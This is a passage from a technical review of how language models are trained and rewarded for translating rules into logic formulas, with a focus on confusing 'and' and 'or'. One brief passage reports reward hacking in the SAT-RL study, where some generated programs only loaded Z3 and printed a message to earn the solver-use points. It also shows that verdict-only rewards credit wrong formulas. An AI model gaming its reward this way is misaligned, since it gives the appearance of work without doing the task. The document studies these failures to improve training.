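The scores in the first row are less impressive than they look because about three-quarters of the statements are faulty, so a checker that rejected everything would score about 0.85. The clearest gain is in naming the type of error, though only FormalRx had been trained on examples of the 28 types. A version trained on the four parts one after another, with repeated training on the earlier ones, scored higher still, reaching 0.792 on correction.

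To test simpler training data, Wang and colleagues trained another checker on errors generated by fixed rules, such as changing a number or a variable's type. None of the rules swapped a connective. The checker caught only 5.3% of the faulty statements in the test. The comparison is biased towards FormalRx, because its training and test errors came from the same process, but it suggests that a checker won't learn to spot wrong connectives from examples of other mistakes.

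FormalRx's advantage also shrank on ConsistencyCheck, a collection of naturally occurring errors from another source. It scored 0.596, compared with 0.565 for the untrained Qwen3-8B and 0.740 for GPT-5-mini. The main scores combine all 28 error types, so they don't show how often FormalRx catches "or" in place of "and". Wang and colleagues suggest using its diagnoses to train translators, but have not tried this.

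### When a right verdict rewards a wrong formula

In reinforcement learning, a model produces several answers, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. The score can depend only on the final result. In *Learning to Model Optimization Problems from Solver Outcomes* (2026), for instance, the main reward depends on whether the model's code produces the known answer.

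A wrong formula can earn full credit this way. Take a problem with two premises:

- A resident qualifies if she is over 65 and has a low income.
- Ann is a resident who is over 65 and has a low income.

The question is whether it follows that Ann qualifies. A faithful translation of the first premise is `if A and B, then Q`, and a faulty one is `if A or B, then Q`. Both lead to the right verdict, because Ann meets both conditions. Changing the second premise separates them:

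| Second premise | Verdict from `if A and B, then Q` | Verdict from `if A or B, then Q` |
|---|---|---|
| Ann is over 65 and has a low income | she qualifies | she qualifies |
| Ann is over 65 but does not have a low income | uncertain | she qualifies |

Many training methods compare each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same problem. Suppose a model translates the first version eight times, four times with "and" and four times with "or". If the reward depends only on the verdict, all eight answers get the same reward, so training does not favor "and" over "or".

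In *LOGICPO*, Vishwanadha, Ghosal and Aditya (2025) ran 30 translations of each FOLIO story through a theorem prover and used the verdicts to choose training examples. A translation that gave the right verdict could become a "preferred" example, and one that gave a wrong verdict or an error could become a "rejected" one. Training then made the preferred translations more likely than the rejected ones. Qwen-2.5 14B's share of correct FOLIO verdicts rose from 60.8%, with two examples in the prompt, to 70.2% after training.

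One of their printed examples shows how this can go wrong. The story says that the SAT, an American college admissions test, was originally not aligned with what high schools teach. The preferred translation of this sentence is:

`for every x, SAT(x) and not aligned(x)`

With its faulty "and", the translation means that everything in the world is an SAT test that isn't aligned. The conclusion to prove is that anything introduced in 2016 is aligned, but another premise covers only SAT tests introduced in 2016. The conclusion therefore follows only if everything introduced in 2016 is an SAT test, which the faulty "and" makes true. With the more sensible `if SAT(x), then not aligned(x)`, the verdict would have been "uncertain" and the translation would have counted as wrong. The rejected translation in the same pair contains the same faulty "and", so the pair doesn't teach the model to avoid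 it.

Connective errors also remained after training. Vishwanadha and colleagues examined 48 translations that had led to the right verdict, all by one of their trained models, and found mistakes with "either ... or" in six. They acknowledge that a formula can be wrong even when the verdict is right.

Rewarding formulas for passing basic checks can also miss logical errors. In *NeuroNL2LTL*, Quansah and Bonnah (2026) trained a model to translate technical requirements into temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" and "until". They rewarded formulas that were syntactically valid, could be true and weren't true in every case. Both `A and B` and `A or B` pass these checks, even when only one matches the requirement. The training raised the share of formulas equivalent to the reference from 18.2% to 27.8%, but 86% passed the checks, so most of those that passed were wrong. In a sample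 of 100 such errors, wrong scope was the most common kind, at 41%.

### Rewarding equivalent formulas

Rewarding equivalence to the reference formula closes this gap if that formula is right. Sun and Meel (2026) tested such a reward on logic puzzles in *SAT-RL*. Each puzzle starts as a formula, and a language model turns each part of it into an English constraint. The model being trained must write a program that encodes the constraints for a solver, then report whether they can all be true together.

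An answer could earn up to 2.2 points: one for a correct verdict, one for a formula equivalent to the original, and 0.1 each for using the required answer format and running the assigned solver without errors. Z3 checked the formulas for equivalence. An answer lost slightly more than one point for a wrong verdict, which discouraged guessing.

Sun and Meel first fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples, then trained it with this reward. They repeated the training three times and averaged the results:

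| Training | Correct verdicts | Equivalent formulas |
|---|---|---|
| full reward | 97.2% | 94.0% |
| no reward for equivalence | 91.2% | 80.6% |

Without the equivalence reward, at least a tenth of the answers had the right verdict but not an equivalent formula. Some programs only loaded Z3 and printed a message, which was enough to earn the 0.1 points for using a solver.

This is the best evidence that rewarding a model for its formulas improves them, but the puzzles are a poor test of how well a model reads connectives. Every formula has the same pattern, with "or" inside the brackets and "and" between them, so a model can learn the pattern and ignore the words. The full training also brought no clear benefit on a separate set of logic problems, some of them from FOLIO. The model got 82.8% of these right, compared with 83.3% for one that Sun and Meel trained with a simpler method and no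 equivalence reward.

An equivalence reward also reinforces any mistakes in the reference formulas. Some references in FOLIO translate "neither A nor B" as `not (A and B)`, and for these the reward penalizes the correct translation.

### A training programme for connectives

None of these studies trained a translator specifically to keep "and" and "or" apart, or to attach "unless" to the right part of a rule. A programme that did so could combine several parts, some of which researchers have tried in other settings:

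| Part | Already tried | Still a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| sentence pairs | questions with and without "not" | rules that differ in one connective or in the scope of an exception |
| reward for equivalence | puzzles with a fixed pattern | rules with nesting and exceptions |
| reward for correct results | one verdict per problem | several discriminating cases per rule |
| balanced examples | more correct formulas for a repair model | equal numbers of each connective, with varied wording |
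| held-out tests | other logic datasets and mathematical collections | new sentence forms and areas of law |

Quansah and Bonnah suggest training models on contrasts between operators, but have not tested this. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) describes a dataset of 105,048 pairs of questions with and without "not", of which 41,957 are for training. Models answer these questions rather than translate them into code. The dataset's builders generated 126,756 pairs and removed about 17% after checking grammar, ambiguity and the scope of the negation. Automatically generated legal rules would need similar checks, because a pair whose intended reading is unclear would teach the model an arbitrary interpretation.

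The simplest training reward gives one point for a formula equivalent to the intended reading and zero for any other. When the model writes ordinary code that a solver can't easily analyse, the trainer can run it on cases that distinguish the intended reading from the wrong ones, such as the three chosen earlier for the resident's grant. The code should earn the point only if it passes every case, because partial credit would reward near misses such as a misplaced exception. *A First-Order Logic-Based Alternative to Reward Models in RLHF* (2025) evaluated reinforcement learning on FOLIO with BLEU and the truth-table score. The truth-table score gives this kind of partial credit, so a higher score there doesn't necessarily mean that the model translates connectives more accurately.

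If most of the training rules need "and", the model can do well by always writing "and". Training on equal numbers of "and" and "or" sentences, and rewarding them in pairs as in the test described earlier, removes this advantage. The training rules should also be balanced between those with an exception that covers the whole list, those with an exception that covers only the last item, and those with no exception. Words such as "either" and topics such as benefits or driving should appear equally often with each structure.

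Balance alone won't help a model that never writes the right connective, because all its answers to a given sentence get the same reward. The model first needs correct examples to imitate. In Sun and Meel's experiment, leaving out this stage cut the share of correct verdicts from 97.2% to 54.9%.

**Held-out tests.** The trainer should hold out whole sentence forms for testing, not just individual sentences. For example, a model might train on "unless" and "except if" and be tested on "save where". It might also train on tax and benefits rules and be tested on immigration rules. This matters because Yu and colleagues found that reference formulas raised the student's score on familiar problems but lowered it on unfamiliar ones.

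The same test should include a large model that has not had this training. Most of the models in these studies are small, and Claude Sonnet 5 solved 93.0% of Sun and Meel's puzzles without it.
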